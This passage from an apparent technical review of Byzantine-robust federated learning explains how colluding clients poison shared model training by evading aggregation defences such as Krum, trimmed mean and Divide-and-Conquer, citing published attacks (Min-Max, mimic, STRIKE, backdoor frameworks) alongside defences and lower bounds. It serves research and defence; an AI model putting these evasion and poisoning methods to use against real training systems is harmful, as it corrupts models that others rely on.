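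With twenty identical copies, and Krum set to tolerate twenty malicious clients, the rule scores each client on its 28 nearest neighbours. For a copy, nineteen of these are the other copies, which add nothing to its score. Each copy therefore scores $9(1+z^2)$, compared with $28\times2=56$ for an honest client.

| Corrupted clients | Krum's $f$ | Honest neighbours counted | Krum selects an attacker if $z$ is below |
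|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 38 | 1 |
| Ten, separate directions | 10 | 38 | 1 |
| Ten identical copies | 10 | 29 | 1.27 |
| Twenty identical copies | 20 | 9 | 2.29 |

The limit rises so fast because each extra colluder adds a neighbour at distance zero and also forces the server to count one fewer neighbour to tolerate it. With 23 colluders, the most that Krum's condition allows among 50 clients, a copy needs only three honest neighbours, and $z$ can reach almost 4.

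The estimation error from pooling lowers these limits only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.23 for ten copies built from ten honest updates. Because Krum selects a single update, the other nine colluders affect the result only as its neighbours.

### An attack that searches for the largest shift

Fang and colleagues turned this kind of support into an attack. Let $s$ record, with a 1 or a −1 for each parameter, whether the shared model would rise or fall in this round without an attack. The colluders try to maximise

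$$s^{\mathsf T}(w-w'),$$

where $w$ is the model that the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ the one it computes with it. Against Krum, they start from the shared model $w_{\text{Re}}$ that the server sent out and look for the largest $\lambda$ for which Krum still selects

$$w_1'=w_{\text{Re}}-\lambda s.$$

The colluders start with an upper bound on $\lambda$ and halve it until Krum picks the crafted model. During the search, they treat all their models as identical. With 100 clients and 20 colluders, the crafted model then has to be near only 59 of the 80 honest ones. Because a server could easily spot exact duplicates, the other colluders then send slightly different models, each at most 0.01 away from the crafted one.

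Colluders who can't see the honest clients' models test their attack beforehand, using models they trained honestly themselves as stand-ins. They add crafted copies to this set until Krum picks one. The attack did more damage when the colluders' models were closer together, which is direct evidence that mutual support matters.

### Pushing in the same direction

Against plain averaging, copies gain nothing from being near each other, but shifting in a common direction still helps. If ten of 50 clients shift by $z$ in the same direction, the average moves by $0.2z\sigma\sqrt d$. If their directions are random, it moves by about $0.06z\sigma\sqrt d$. Over 100 rounds, the ratio between these movements grows from about three to about 30 if the colluding clients keep their direction while clients acting alone choose new random ones each round.

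Clients can get the benefit of a shared direction without communicating, as long as they have the same aim. *XFED* (2026) considers clients that exchange no information but have a common aim because they are infected with the same malware.

Colluding clients also gain against the trimmed mean by pushing in the same direction. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients send values below every honest one, and the server deletes the 20 lowest and the 20 highest values of each parameter. This removes every corrupted value, but it also removes the 20 highest honest values and none of the lowest. If honest values are normally distributed, the average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations too low. One client doing the same would lower the average by about 0.014 standard deviations, so twenty together shift it about 30 times as far as one. If ten of the twenty sent very high values instead, the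 effects would cancel.

In Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean and the median, the colluders send values below the lowest honest one for a parameter that would otherwise rise, and above the highest for one that would otherwise fall. If they can't see the honest values, they choose values three to four standard deviations from their own average.

Such values stand out too much to get past Krum. In the simple model, their squared distance from an honest update is about 13, compared with 2 between two honest updates. When Fang and colleagues used this attack against Krum, the error rate stayed at 0.14.

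Against the trimmed mean and the median, colluders need to oppose the direction of training as well as push together. Fang and colleagues also tested an undirected attack, in which colluders tried to move each parameter as far as possible either way. With a linear classifier on MNIST, the trimmed mean's error was 0.10 under the undirected attack and 0.52 when the colluders opposed the direction of training. The median's error rose from 0.12 to 0.29. Krum's error was high under both attacks, at 0.87 for the undirected one and 0.80 for the directed one. The undirected attack may work on Krum because it pushes all parameters the same way in every round, so its effect accumulates.

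### How much damage the colluders did

The following table gives error rates for neural networks with 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted. CH-MNIST contains tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, in eight classes. "Random" clients draw each parameter at random from the range of the clients' honest models.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Random | Colluders know only their own models | Colluders know all models |
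|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, median | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| CH-MNIST, median | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Twenty clients sending random values do almost no harm on MNIST, while twenty colluders make Krum's model nearly useless. But this comparison doesn't isolate the value of collusion, because the random values aren't chosen to do harm. Fang and colleagues didn't test a better control, which would be twenty clients that each run the attack separately, using only their own data.

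Another experiment compared one client with twenty, using data poisoning. The 240 poisoned training examples took ten days to compute and were given either all to one client or at random to twenty clients. Under plain averaging, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.11 with one client and to 0.15 with twenty. A single client has one hundredth of the weight in the average, however bad its data is. Under the robust rules, neither arrangement raised the error by more than 0.02.

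### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker may not know which rule the server uses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed two attacks for that case. Both start from the average of the honest gradients the attacker knows, $\bar g$, and add a harmful direction $p$ multiplied by a factor $\gamma$:

$$g_m=\bar g+\gamma p.$$

All colluders send the same $g_m$, with $\gamma$ as large as a distance constraint allows. In Min-Max, the malicious gradient may be no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other:

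$$\max_i\lVert g_m-g_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest gradients may be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest gradient:

$$\sum_i\lVert g_m-g_i\rVert^2\le\max_i\sum_j\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2.$$

In the simple model, both constraints allow a shift of about $z=1$, so any difference between them must come from honest clients being unequally spread. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say Min-Max usually permits a larger shift. Min-Sum therefore gets past Krum and Bulyan more easily, while Min-Max does more damage under rules that average the updates they accept.

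Neither constraint accounts for the support that copies give each other. Attackers who know the aggregation rule can also exploit this support, by raising $\gamma$ until the rule stops selecting their update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search up and down for this point, whereas Fang and colleagues stop at the first value that works, which may be only half the largest value that works.

The tailored attack on Multi-Krum is designed to get every colluder's update accepted. With 50 clients, ten of them colluding, the version of the rule considered here can keep at most 27 updates. If it keeps 27, including all ten from the colluders, the colluders have 37% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average of all 50.

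#### Rehearsing the attack

The harmful direction $p$ can be the reversed average gradient, its reversed signs, or the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed gradient made the model 4.7 percentage points more accurate, while the reversed signs made it 24.1 points less accurate. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the negative standard deviations did the most damage.

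Colluders can find the best attack direction by simulating a small federation among themselves. On MNIST, the attacker used the data of its 20 clients to simulate 20 honest clients, added four malicious ones, and tried each direction. The direction that worked best in the simulation also worked best in the real system. A lone client could split up its own data to do the same, but it would have much less data to use.

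#### Accuracy losses

The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when 20% of clients are malicious. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The columns for attackers who know the rule show the tailored attack, and the other two columns show whichever of Min-Max and Min-Sum reduced accuracy more.

| Dataset and rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows rule and honest updates | Knows rule only | Knows honest updates only | Knows neither |
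|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Purchase, Krum | 62.1 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 61.1 |
| Purchase, Multi-Krum | 91.9 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 92.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 16.9 | 26.8 |
| MNIST, Krum | 88.6 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
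| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 96.1 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 96.2 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 69.3 | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 78.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 86.7 | 24.3 | 20.1 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

Except on FEMNIST, a fifth of the clients can usually learn nearly everything they need by pooling their own data, and seeing the honest updates adds little. Clients in the first three datasets all draw their data from one distribution, while each FEMNIST client has one person's handwriting. On FEMNIST, the tailored attack on Krum nearly fails without the honest updates. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is the average of only three runs with different random starts.

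Colluders lose some of their advantage when the server selects only some clients in each round. With ten of 50 clients selected per round on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean lost 14.0 points to the tailored attack with full knowledge, instead of 45.8. Krum still lost 34.0 points, instead of 43.6. If ten of the 50 clients are corrupted, a random selection of ten includes at most one of them in about 35% of rounds, so a selected colluder often has no other colluder in its round.

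#### Overwhelming the leave-one-out check

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also attacked Fang and colleagues' ERR and LFR, which compare the shared model with and without each client's update. Their colluders all send the same enormous vector. The robust aggregation rule rejects these vectors even when one is left out, so removing a colluder hardly changes the shared model. ERR and LFR therefore give colluders and honest clients almost the same score and let some colluders through. On MNIST, with trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, accuracy fell by 84.2 points.

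Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call these defences "fundamentally broken", but this result depends on how the server combines the updates that pass the check. Fang and colleagues describe a server that applies the robust rule again to those updates, and if that rule is the trimmed mean, it should remove enormous values. The collapse in the 2021 test suggests that the server averaged the updates instead.

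### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, Divide-and-Conquer, takes advantage of the fact that colluders push in the same direction. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, 10,000 in their tests, and subtracts the average update. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction $v$ in which the updates vary most. Each client gets the outlier score

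$$s_i=\langle x_i-\bar x,\,v\rangle^2,$$

computed on the chosen parameters. The server removes the clients with the highest scores, as many as it assumes are malicious, and averages the rest. It can repeat this with other subsets and keep only clients that pass every time.

The simple model shows why this can succeed where total distance fails. Suppose ten of 50 clients send the mean with the same shift of $z=1$. Over 10,000 parameters, they create a variance of about $1{,}600\sigma^2$ along their common direction. Honest noise produces at most about $230\sigma^2$ in any direction, so the coalition stands out. A client that shifts in its own direction adds only about $200\sigma^2$ along it, so ten such clients would be much harder to find, though they would do less harm under averaging.

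With a fifth of the updates malicious, the lemma behind the defence requires their mean to be only about $5.5\sigma$ from the honest mean in total length, and in this example it is $100\sigma$ away. But the lemma applies to entire distributions, and a server has only one sample of 50 updates.

The defence worked well in tests where clients had similar data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack specifically against it, which was the most damaging attack in most of these tests. With 20% of clients malicious, the largest loss was 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 (with the network used in the table above), 1.8 on Purchase and 1.9 on MNIST.

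The improvement over earlier defences is very large on CIFAR-10 but small on the two easier datasets, Purchase and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the same table shows that every earlier rule lost more than 36 points against a fully informed attacker. The introduction to *Manipulating the Byzantine* claims that losses fell from 11.6 to 1.8 points on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. But the detailed results include an older rule, adaptive federated averaging, which never lost more than 3.4 points on Purchase or 2.5 on MNIST. That rule rejects updates whose direction differs too much from the average. It is no substitute for the new defence, because it lost 47 points on CIFAR-10.

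Divide-and-Conquer fails on FEMNIST if the attacker sees the honest updates. Min-Sum then lowers accuracy by 79.3 points, to 7.3%. If the attacker doesn't see them, the largest drop is 12.7 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST do not share one direction, so the direction of greatest variance no longer identifies the colluders reliably. Like Krum, the defence also requires the number of malicious clients.

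### Coalitions that share only a target

The coalitions in Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' experiments coordinated much less. Their members all trained the model to classify the digit 4 as a 7, but didn't adapt their updates to the defence. The server selected ten of the 1,000 clients at random in each round.

A single malicious client that multiplied its update by ten had little effect, and only for a few rounds after the server picked it. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, the attack succeeded against plain averaging even though each client only doubled its update. This shows that the number of malicious clients matters, but comparing one client with a hundred provides little evidence about coordination.

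With 20% of clients malicious, rejecting updates by their distance from the average gave the worst results, because the attackers pull the average towards their own updates and so stand out less. The median, Krum and checking each model's accuracy on the server's own data all worked well. With 40% malicious, the distance check and the median did badly, while Krum and the accuracy check still gave good results.

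The median fails because, if 40% of all clients are malicious, a random selection of ten contains at least five malicious clients in 37% of rounds. Krum's success, however, seems inconsistent with the attacks above.

The likely reason is that these clients doubled their updates. Doubling an update doubles its noise, so two malicious updates have a squared distance of 8 in the simple model, compared with 2 for two honest ones. Although the attackers shared an aim, their updates were too far apart to support each other as neighbours. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that Krum is "of particular interest" for its effectiveness, but their result holds only for colluders who do not try to look alike.

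### How the attacks compare in newer tests

Min-Max and Min-Sum are still standard test attacks, and they still do serious damage to distance-based rules. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that they harmed existing defences more than the other attacks it tested. Training with the geometric median did not produce a useful model under either attack. The paper's own method continued to converge, but it relies on a trusted reference direction.

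*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) compared twelve methods under the Min-Max attack on two image datasets. Its two new methods did best under attack, but an older method was more accurate without one.

The damage varies widely between tests. In *DP2Guard* (2025), Multi-Krum reached 95.0% accuracy on MNIST under Min-Max with 20% of clients malicious, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured a loss of about 16 points. The choice of harmful direction may be one reason. *DP2Guard* describes using the average honest gradient scaled to unit length, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the sign-based direction did 3 to 15 points more damage on MNIST against rules other than Krum. With 40% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum fell to 85.5%, while Divide-and-Conquer and FLTrust both reached 94.1%.

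The ranking of the attacks also changes. In one comparison in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean raised that rule's error from 0.08 to 0.42, while Min-Max and Min-Sum raised it only to 0.12. The median's error rose from 0.07 to 0.58 under Fang and colleagues' attack and to about 0.20 under the other two. Under plain averaging, none of these attacks raised the error above 0.13. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had said that Fang and colleagues' attack works well on the artificially uneven data they created and poorly elsewhere. A defence tested against only one of these attacks may therefore look better than it is.

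Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that the 2021 method "completely fails" against three newer defences, FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector. Their own attacks got past all three, but were meant to plant a backdoor rather than lower overall accuracy.

The attack on MDAM shows that sending identical updates can help colluders get selected under other rules too. MDAM selects the $n-f$ clients whose two most distant updates are as close together as possible. A group containing $f$ identical copies needs only $n-2f$ honest members, so it has fewer pairs that could be far apart. The colluders move their shared update towards the honest average until MDAM selects a group containing the copies.

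A newer defence that beats Krum and the median may still not beat plain averaging. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested its method, FedTether, against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. With three of ten clients corrupted, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20.2% with Multi-Krum, 23.4% with the median, 35.3% with FedTether and 35.5% with plain averaging.

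## Why do differences between honest clients make disguise easier?

The simple model used so far gives all honest clients the same mean, so their updates differ only by chance. Real clients' updates also differ because their data differ. Suppose each parameter varies between clients with standard deviation $\sigma$ from random sampling and $h$ from differences in data. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2(\sigma^2+h^2)d$, and a colluder who sends the shifted mean looks ordinary as long as the shift per parameter stays below $\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}$. If $h^2=3\sigma^2$, this limit is twice what it would be with sampling noise alone.

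Clients can reduce the sampling noise by using larger batches, or by sending a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum. Neither reduces $h$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) make the same point about variance reduction in general in *Robust Distributed Learning*. It counters attackers who hide in gradient noise but helps little when honest clients hold different data. These differences directly help the Min-Max attack, because the largest shift it permits doubles if all distances between honest updates double.

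Differences between honest clients don't help every attacker. Colluders who can't see honest updates have to guess them from their own data, which represent other clients' data poorly when clients differ, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results on FEMNIST suggest.

### Honest clients that look corrupted

Distance-based rules can fail when honest clients hold different data, even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a network on MNIST with 24 honest clients. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by label and divided them among the clients in equal blocks. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. When the clients had similar data, all of these rules exceeded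 97%.

The failure is worse than it looks from these figures, because the test images had the same imbalance. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised only the three most common about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

The clients with rare digits were honest, but the rules treated them as outliers because their updates were unlike the majority's. Loss-based rules carry a similar risk, and Li and colleagues admit that ARFL may discount clients whose data is hard to learn.

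### The mimic attack

Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack to exploit this weakness by having all colluders copy the update of one honest client. Suppose four honest clients send +1 and four send −1, so the honest mean is 0, and two colluders copy a client that sent +1. The plain average is then 0.2, but the median is 1 because six of the ten values are +1. Krum also picks +1, and a trimmed mean that deletes the two lowest and two highest values gives 0.33.

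Every colluder matches an honest client exactly, so no distance test can reject a colluder's value without also rejecting the honest clients that sent it. The median's error also grows as honest clients' values move further apart. If the honest clients had sent +10 and −10, the error would be 10. The colluders have to agree on whom to copy, because if one copied +1 and the other −1, they would cancel out.

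Attackers can copy any honest client, but Karimireddy and colleagues choose one that does more damage when copied. The attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those updates vary most, and copy a client whose update lies far along it. They keep using that direction afterwards, so the bias accumulates over rounds.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, with five mimics among 25 clients. Here all digits were equally common.

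| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the mean, pulls in any update that lies more than a set radius from that guess, and averages the results. If every update lies within the radius, the method is identical to plain averaging, which may be why it did so well here.

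The attack barely harms plain averaging. Its effect on the robust rules is less certain, because the table has no results for them without an attack. Krum would have performed poorly anyway, because it adopts one client's update per round and each honest client held images of roughly one digit.

### Two worlds that look the same to the server

The mimic attack defeats particular rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues give an argument that applies to every rule. They describe two situations in which the server receives identical information but should produce different models.

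Suppose eight clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Six clients have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and two have the loss $(x-2)^2/2$, which is lowest at 2.

- In one world, all eight clients are honest and the two have unusual data. The average loss is lowest at $x=0.5$.
- In the other world, the two are colluders who behave as if they had such data. The average loss of the six honest clients is lowest at $x=0$.

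The server can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in each.

In general, let $\delta$ be the corrupted fraction and let $\zeta^2$ limit the mean squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Whatever model $x$ the server produces, in at least one of the two worlds

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4},$$

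where $f$ is the average honest loss. In the example, $\delta=1/4$ and $\zeta=1$, which gives $1/16=0.25^2$. (The same argument puts the excess loss at $\delta\zeta^2/8\mu$ or more, where $\mu$ is the curvature. Karimireddy and colleagues print twice that, apparently by mistake.)

More training rounds or a better aggregation rule can't remove this error. Client-reported losses can't remove it either, because the bound holds even when the server knows every client's entire loss function, and colluders can report losses that fit the data they pretend to have. The bound therefore applies to both ARFL and Krum.

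In the scenario with colluders, the honest clients are all alike, and a server designed on that assumption would reject the two colluders immediately. The error arises because the server has to allow for honest clients with unusual data.

### A breakdown point below one half

The breakdown point is the share of corrupted clients at which no method can guarantee a useful result. The classical value is one half, because two groups of equal size can each claim to be the honest one. Allouah and colleagues show that the true value can be much lower.

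They object to a fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ because it fails even in simple regression. If one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0, the difference between them grows without limit as $\theta$ does. They therefore let the limit grow with the gradient of the average honest loss $\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$:

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2,$$

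where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients. With $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$, a guarantee is possible only if

$$\frac fn<\frac1{2+B^2},$$

and even then the squared gradient can remain as large as

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

If 20% of clients are corrupted, this floor is $G^2/12$ at $B=0$ and $G^2/4$ at $B^2=2$. It grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 3.

The proof again uses two worlds. In both, one group of $f$ clients has a steep loss with its minimum at a point $z$, and another group of $f$ has an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0. One group is corrupted in the first world and the other in the second. The remaining clients are honest in both worlds, but their losses are nearly flat, so they have little effect on where the average loss is lowest. The server must in effect choose between two groups of equal size, although far fewer than half of the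 clients are corrupted. A larger $B$ allows the remaining clients' losses to be flatter.

Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment on MNIST in which each of ten honest clients held a single digit and up to nine others sent reversed gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians failed once more than a quarter of the clients were corrupted, even with a mixing step described below. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. This agreement with the theory is only suggestive, because they could only roughly estimate $B$, and the failure of four rules doesn't show that every rule would fail.

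The convergence guarantees for actual rules require $B^2$ to be smaller than the theoretical limit. The proof requires $\kappa B^2<1$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness coefficient. With 4 of 20 clients corrupted, the theoretical limit on $B^2$ is 3, but Bareilles and colleagues' bounds on $\kappa$ for Multi-Krum mean that the proof covers that rule only if $B^2$ is below some value between 0.23 and 0.77.

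### Assumptions that would escape the bound

The lower bound disappears if all honest clients' losses have a common minimum. Their gradients then all shrink to zero as training converges, $G$ is zero, and colluders lose their cover. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this typically holds for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. They prove that training then reaches the true optimum if

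$$B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. Their measurements support part of the argument, because $B^2$ fell as they made the network wider.

The condition is strict, since $B^2$ must be below 0.083 when $c=1$ and 20% of clients are corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that one can always describe the same clients with a smaller $B^2$ and a larger $\zeta^2$, but this brings back the error term that overparameterisation was supposed to remove. Extra parameters also can't reconcile clients who give different labels to identical inputs, such as two people who complete the same sentence differently.

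Clean data on the server can also help, because colluders can't forge it. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, weight each update by how much it lowers the loss on such data, and need only one honest client. Their error bound still contains $3\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the part of the difference between honest clients that doesn't shrink with the gradient. They call this term unavoidable when there are Byzantine clients. The two-worlds argument doesn't prove this for a server whose data represents all honest clients, but in *Bant* the server's data comes from only one client's distribution.

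Molodtsov and colleagues also report an error in the convergence proof for Zeno. The proof treats the new model as independent of the examples that the server used to score the updates, although those scores determined the model. If the objection is correct, Zeno's published bound doesn't follow from its proof, but the experimental results are unaffected.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, and passes only the bucket averages to the robust rule. This reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$.

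In the example with four honest +1s, four honest −1s and two mimics, randomly grouping the ten clients into buckets of two gives five averages. Most buckets that contain a −1 also contain a +1 and average to 0. The median of the five averages is 0 in 20 of every 21 shuffles and 1 in the other, so its average error is about 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the plain average.

The drawback of bucketing is that one corrupted client can distort its whole bucket's average. Suppose that three of ten clients send the same enormous value. The ordinary median still returns an honest value, but with buckets of two, the three colluders land in different buckets in two thirds of shuffles. They then control three of the five bucket averages, and therefore the median.

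Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this by limiting the bucket size to $\delta_{\max}/\delta$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest corrupted share of buckets the rule can handle. $\delta_{\max}$ is just below one quarter for Krum and one half for the medians. The guarantee then bounds the squared error by a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. For the coordinate-wise median, their proof adds a factor equal to the number of parameters, which makes the bound useless for large networks. They suspect that this factor comes from their analysis, not the rule.

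Buckets of two raised accuracy under the mimic attack from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median. On the imbalanced data without attackers, the three rules reached between 93.3% and 97.3%. Even with bucketing, none of the three matched plain averaging in either test. Krum's guarantee also did not cover the mimic test, because with 20% of clients corrupted it allows only a bucket size of 1, which means no bucketing.

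### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing*, which shares several authors with *Robust Distributed Learning*, criticises bucketing for relying on a lucky shuffle. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces each update by the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself,

$$y_i=\frac1{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $x_i$, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

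In the mimic example, with $f=2$, mixing replaces each +1 with the average of six +1s and two −1s, or 0.5, and each −1 with the average of four +1s and four −1s, or 0. The median is then 0.5. Its error is half what it was without mixing, but still larger than the plain average's. Mixing does much better against crude attacks. If three of ten clients send the same enormous value and $f=3$, every honest client's seven nearest updates are the seven honest ones, so the median is exactly the honest mean.

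The proof shows that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

When the corrupted share is small, this achieves the best possible dependence on $f/n$. With 4 of 20 clients corrupted, however, the formula gives $2(\kappa+1)$, which is larger than $\kappa$. The bound therefore shows no improvement at the corruption levels most experiments use, although the actual coefficient may be much lower.

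The experiments are more encouraging. *Fixing by Mixing* tested each rule on very uneven MNIST data, with 4 of 17 clients corrupted, against five attacks: the mimic attack, LIE, inner-product manipulation, reversed gradients and flipped labels. The table gives each rule's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that damaged it most. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
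|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing has a large advantage for every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse. With mixing, the mimic attack was no longer a serious threat, as every rule stayed at 96% or above. LIE and inner-product manipulation did the most damage. These figures are all the highest accuracy at any point during training, which overstates how well defences work if their models later get worse. Even by this measure, the best worst-case result is 19 points below the accuracy reached without an attack.

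### Hiding in the densest group

Bucketing and mixing both reduce the differences between updates, but honest updates may also be unevenly distributed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that many honest gradients form a dense group away from the honest mean. Suppose that six honest clients send 0 and two honest clients with rare data send 4. The honest mean is 1, but the dense group is at 0. If two colluders also send 0 and Multi-Krum selects eight updates, all eight can be zeros, and the clients with rare data then have no influence.

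The attack, STRIKE, looks for such a group and joins it. It has two steps:

- The attacker computes the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients. It moves from the mean towards the median and selects the $n-2f$ honest gradients that lie farthest in that direction.
- All colluders then send the selected group's average, shifted away from the overall honest mean. The shift is as large as possible while the distance to every member of the group stays within the group's own diameter.

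When the $f$ colluders join a group of $n-2f$ honest clients, the group has $n-f$ members, exactly the number that a rule designed to tolerate $f$ corrupted clients should trust. The other $f$ honest clients then look like the attackers. The attacker needs to see the honest gradients to do this.

The table compares percentage accuracy under STRIKE with that under the most damaging of six older attacks, including LIE, Min-Max and the mimic attack. ImageNet-12 is a subset of the ImageNet photographs.

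| Rule | CIFAR-10: STRIKE | CIFAR-10: older | ImageNet-12: STRIKE | ImageNet-12: older | FEMNIST: STRIKE | FEMNIST: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 42.9 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 52.7 | 22.1 | 62.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.3 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Geometric median | 52.9 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 39.4 | 66.2 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 59.2 | 60.8 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 |

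STRIKE's advantage over older attacks is small on CIFAR-10 and often very large on the other two datasets. The most notable gap, 58 points against the Divide-and-Conquer defence on FEMNIST, depends on how well the older attacks worked. Liu and colleagues measured 77% accuracy under Min-Sum, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had used it to reduce accuracy to 7.3% on the same dataset. The set-ups differ, but part of STRIKE's lead may come from comparing it with weak versions of the older attacks.

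Mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, made defences weaker against STRIKE on ImageNet-12. Accuracy under the attack fell from 43.0% to 39.6% for the coordinate-wise median and from 53.4% to 38.9% for Divide-and-Conquer. This is consistent with how mixing works, since it gives extra weight to the densest group of updates, which here includes those from the colluders.

The evidence that the dense group exists is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. It consists mainly of two-dimensional plots made with locally linear embedding, a technique that keeps neighbouring points together but can distort how densely they lie. Liu and colleagues also found that STRIKE's lead shrinks as clients' data become more alike, as their explanation predicts.

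### When the plain mean is the better choice

Plain averaging has the smallest error of the standard rules in the mimic example and the best accuracy in the mimic experiment. Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the mean also has a smaller learning error than leading robust rules when the corrupted clients do nothing worse than train on wrong labels and the honest clients' data differ enough. Under these conditions, no method can improve on the mean's error by more than a constant factor.

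Both conditions matter. A client that computes its update correctly from mislabelled data can't choose an arbitrary vector, which limits how far it can shift the average. Robust rules are designed to withstand much worse attacks, but they do so by discounting honest clients' updates, which reduces accuracy more when those clients differ more. *Fixing by Mixing* reports that, with flipped labels and very uneven data, Krum reached 12.8% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 33.3% and the trimmed mean 36.9%. With mixing, all three exceeded 93%, so the mean's advantage over basic robust rules may not extend to improved ones.

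A server that chooses the mean for these reasons relies on every corrupted client to follow the training procedure, because a single client that sends an arbitrary vector can still ruin the average.

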